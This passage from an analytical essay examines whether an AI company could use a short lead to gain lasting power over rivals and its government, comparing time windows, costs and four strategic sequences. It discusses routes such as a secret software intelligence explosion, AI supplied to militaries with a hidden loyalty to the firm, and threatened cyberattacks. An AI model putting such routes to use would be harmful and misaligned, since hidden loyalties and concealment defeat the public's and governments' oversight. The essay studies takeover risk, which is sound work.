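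These warnings apply to the probabilities a critic assigns, but a real conflict between conditions doesn't depend on how the critic divides up the scenario. A firm cannot sell a model to the public and also be its only user, whether the critic lists this as two conditions or one. A critic can test a supposed conflict by merging the two conditions and checking whether the difficulty remains. Merging money and compute removes most of the difficulty, because the firm can spend the money on chips. Merging money and secrecy leaves most of it, because the firm still has to pay its suppliers without showing customers its best model.

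Success in the earlier stages can also make the later ones harder. A firm that has built a trillion dollars' worth of factories has shown that it can raise money and organise construction, but its government has had time to see the factories and decide what to do about them.

### Comparing the windows

Even if the conditions are compatible, they might not last long enough. A firm has to build lasting power before its lead ends, its money runs out or the state stops it:

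time to build < the shortest of (lead over rivals, money in hand, time before the state notices + time it takes to act)

Power is lasting if the firm would still have it after its rivals caught up. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives an extreme example of a country using a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the country could stay dominant long after others had matched its technology. A firm that only wanted to resist its own government would need far less, but it would still have to turn its lead into something durable, such as factories or weapons.

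Recent leads among AI models have been short. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of test results for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none for longer than 98 days.

A firm's lead can last longer than a single model's. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then o1 led for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. The index counts any improvement, however small, as a change of leader. It also includes hardly any unreleased models, so a firm with a better model in-house could be further ahead than the index shows.

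Governments can also defend themselves with open-weight models. From January to May 2026, the best of these were about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI, or six months on a stricter test. The true gap may be larger, partly because firms don't release all their best models. If the leading firm refused to sell to the government and no rival could replace it, the government would still have AI perhaps half a year out of date.

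The table compares these windows with two cases, a nine-month industrial build and a six-week software improvement. The money is Anthropic's cash and short-term investments after its share offering, about $210 billion.

| Window | Rough length | Nine-month build | Six-week software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | Seven weeks to six months | Too slow | Fits |
| Money in hand | Two years of compute bills, or a fifth of the first $1 trillion of factories | Too expensive | Fits |
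| Time before the state notices and acts | One to eight months for factories, at least two and a half for software | Too slow | Fits |

### A build that takes nine months

Davidson's firm needs nine months to outgrow the rest of the world, even if its capital doubles every month. If its lead lasted four months, it would have $16 trillion of capital when rivals caught up, about 4% of the world's total. It would then spend the remaining five months competing with firms whose AI was as good as its own and which could multiply their machines just as quickly.

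The state would probably stop the firm sooner. If officials noticed the construction after a month and acted within three days, as they did with Fable 5, the firm would have about $2 trillion of factories, all within reach of the police. If officials first spent seven months replacing the firm's AI, as the Pentagon did with Claude, they would act after eight months, still too early for the firm to have surpassed the state.

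If the firm built only $10 trillion of factories, which might be enough to resist its own state, it could finish within its four-month lead. It would still need the first $1 trillion, and its government would have to let the factories multiply for most of that time. At this scale, the government's reaction is therefore a more serious obstacle than the firm's rivals.

### A software gain of a few weeks

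A firm that improved only its software could move much faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a roughly 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress into four months or less, and a 10% chance that it would fit at least ten years of progress into the same period. These figures come from a model whose main inputs are guesses. Three years of progress in four months is nine times the normal speed, so a year of progress would take about six weeks.

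That would fit within all three windows. The firm could pay for six weeks of compute from its savings, and its rivals might not have overtaken it. If officials relied on industry gossip or quarterly reports, they might not yet know that anything had happened.

A better model does not give a firm lasting power. GPT-4 was the leading model for almost a year, and OpenAI still had to obey court orders. A year's lead would give a firm far more power if its AI could break into most computer systems, but the police could still enter its data centres.

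The firm would need a second step, and most of the options are slower than the software. For example, the firm might try to get police forces and armies to use AI that secretly obeyed the firm. A government might take as long to adopt a new firm's AI as the Pentagon took to replace Claude. Together with the six weeks, that comes to more than eight months, and by then the government might have other suppliers with models just as good.

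A firm that already supplied the military could send it a new version sooner, but the military would decide when to install it. A hidden loyalty in the AI could outlast the firm's lead over its rivals, provided that nobody found it and the military kept using the AI.

Threatening a cyberattack would be quicker, but a government might give in for only a few weeks, and the firm would have to use that time to prepare something more durable.

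Faster progress generally helps a firm more against its government than against its rivals. AI could speed up research and construction, but courts and legislatures would probably take almost as long as they do now. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a transition to superintelligence lasting ten years would be much less likely to leave one company or government dominant. Its author agreed with a commenter who suggested that a fast transition would favour the developer over its government.

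A rival seven weeks behind could still start its own explosion seven weeks later. At nine times the normal speed, the leader would by then be more than a year ahead in ability, but it might have only those seven weeks to use the advantage.

### Four sequences

A firm might avoid some of the conflicts by meeting the conditions in a particular order. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Sequence | Conflict it avoids | Conflict it keeps | What would have to be true |
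|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden laboratory throughout | Officials and rivals have nothing to react to | Secrecy against revenue, and secrecy against building factories | Savings or hidden income last until the end, and software is enough to gain lasting power |
| Open growth, then a short secret phase | Secrecy against revenue, because the firm earns the money first | Dependence on suppliers, and secrecy against building factories | The lead outlasts the secret phase, and suppliers and officials do nothing during it |
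| Open growth throughout | Everything that comes from having to hide | Visible growth against non-interference, and selling the best model against keeping a lead | The state holds back until it is too late, and rivals fail to catch up |
| Integrated industrial group | Much of the dependence on outside capital and rented compute | Dependence on foreign chip factories and on the state's permission to operate | One group has both the best AI and the factories, and the state leaves it alone |

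A hidden laboratory would probably struggle to get ahead. It could not raise as much money as firms that sell openly, so it would have fewer chips and would need a discovery that made very capable AI much cheaper to develop. If such a discovery were possible, better-funded firms might soon make it too, and they could use it on far more chips.

A firm could fund itself much more easily by growing openly before a short secret phase. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year. More than 1,000 companies were spending over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as two months earlier. Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview at the time, so a firm can grow very quickly by selling weaker models while keeping its best one from the public.

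Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave the government access to it, so the case is little evidence of whether a firm could keep the secret phase hidden. But it suggests how short that phase might have to be. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3, against 161.0 for Fable 5, the first comparable model that Anthropic sold to everyone. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic's private lead lasted only about eight weeks by this measure, though its lead in hacking probably lasted longer.

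The firm would also have to choose when to stop growing openly. If it stopped too early, it would have less cash and fewer chips for the secret phase. If it waited, it could have more of both, but by then its rivals might have caught up and its government might have passed new laws. A firm can't know in advance how long its next lead will last, so it might only recognise the best moment afterwards.

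A firm that grew openly throughout would need its government to hold back for much longer. If the state had a 5% chance of stopping the firm in any month, the firm would have a 63% chance of lasting nine months but only a 9% chance of lasting four years. This calculation treats each month as a separate stage, which is the kind of reasoning Harms criticises. A government that had done nothing for two years might be too dependent on the firm to act at all, but the monthly risk would probably rise as the firm became more threatening.

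Governments sometimes notice a danger and fail to deal with it. Carlsmith compares the risks of AI with climate change, which remains unsolved although the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896. This gives some reason to think that a firm could grow openly without its government stopping it. But climate change involves almost every country and industry, while a government that feared a single firm could stop it with an order.

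An integrated industrial group would start with much of what the others have to build or rent. Alphabet and SpaceX come closest to being such a group, but no group in 2026 combined the best AI with large-scale robot production. SpaceX was also some way behind in AI. Its Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, scored 149 on Epoch AI's index, twelve points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Rankings change within weeks, so SpaceX could catch up on AI much sooner than an AI company could build factories.

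Several companies, such as an AI developer, a robot maker and a chip designer, could try to form such a group by agreement. Davidson's essay for Forethought raises an objection to alliances of countries that also applies here. If 51 of 100 equal partners could combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join, or join but keep a way to protect themselves. A group under one owner would have less of this problem, but creating one through mergers would need approval from competition authorities.

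These sequences partly overlap. An integrated group could grow openly for years and then keep its best model for itself, which would combine the advantages of several of them. All four also face the same government. If it was willing to stop one kind of firm, it would probably stop the others, so the chance that at least one sequence succeeds is lower than it would be if each faced a different government.
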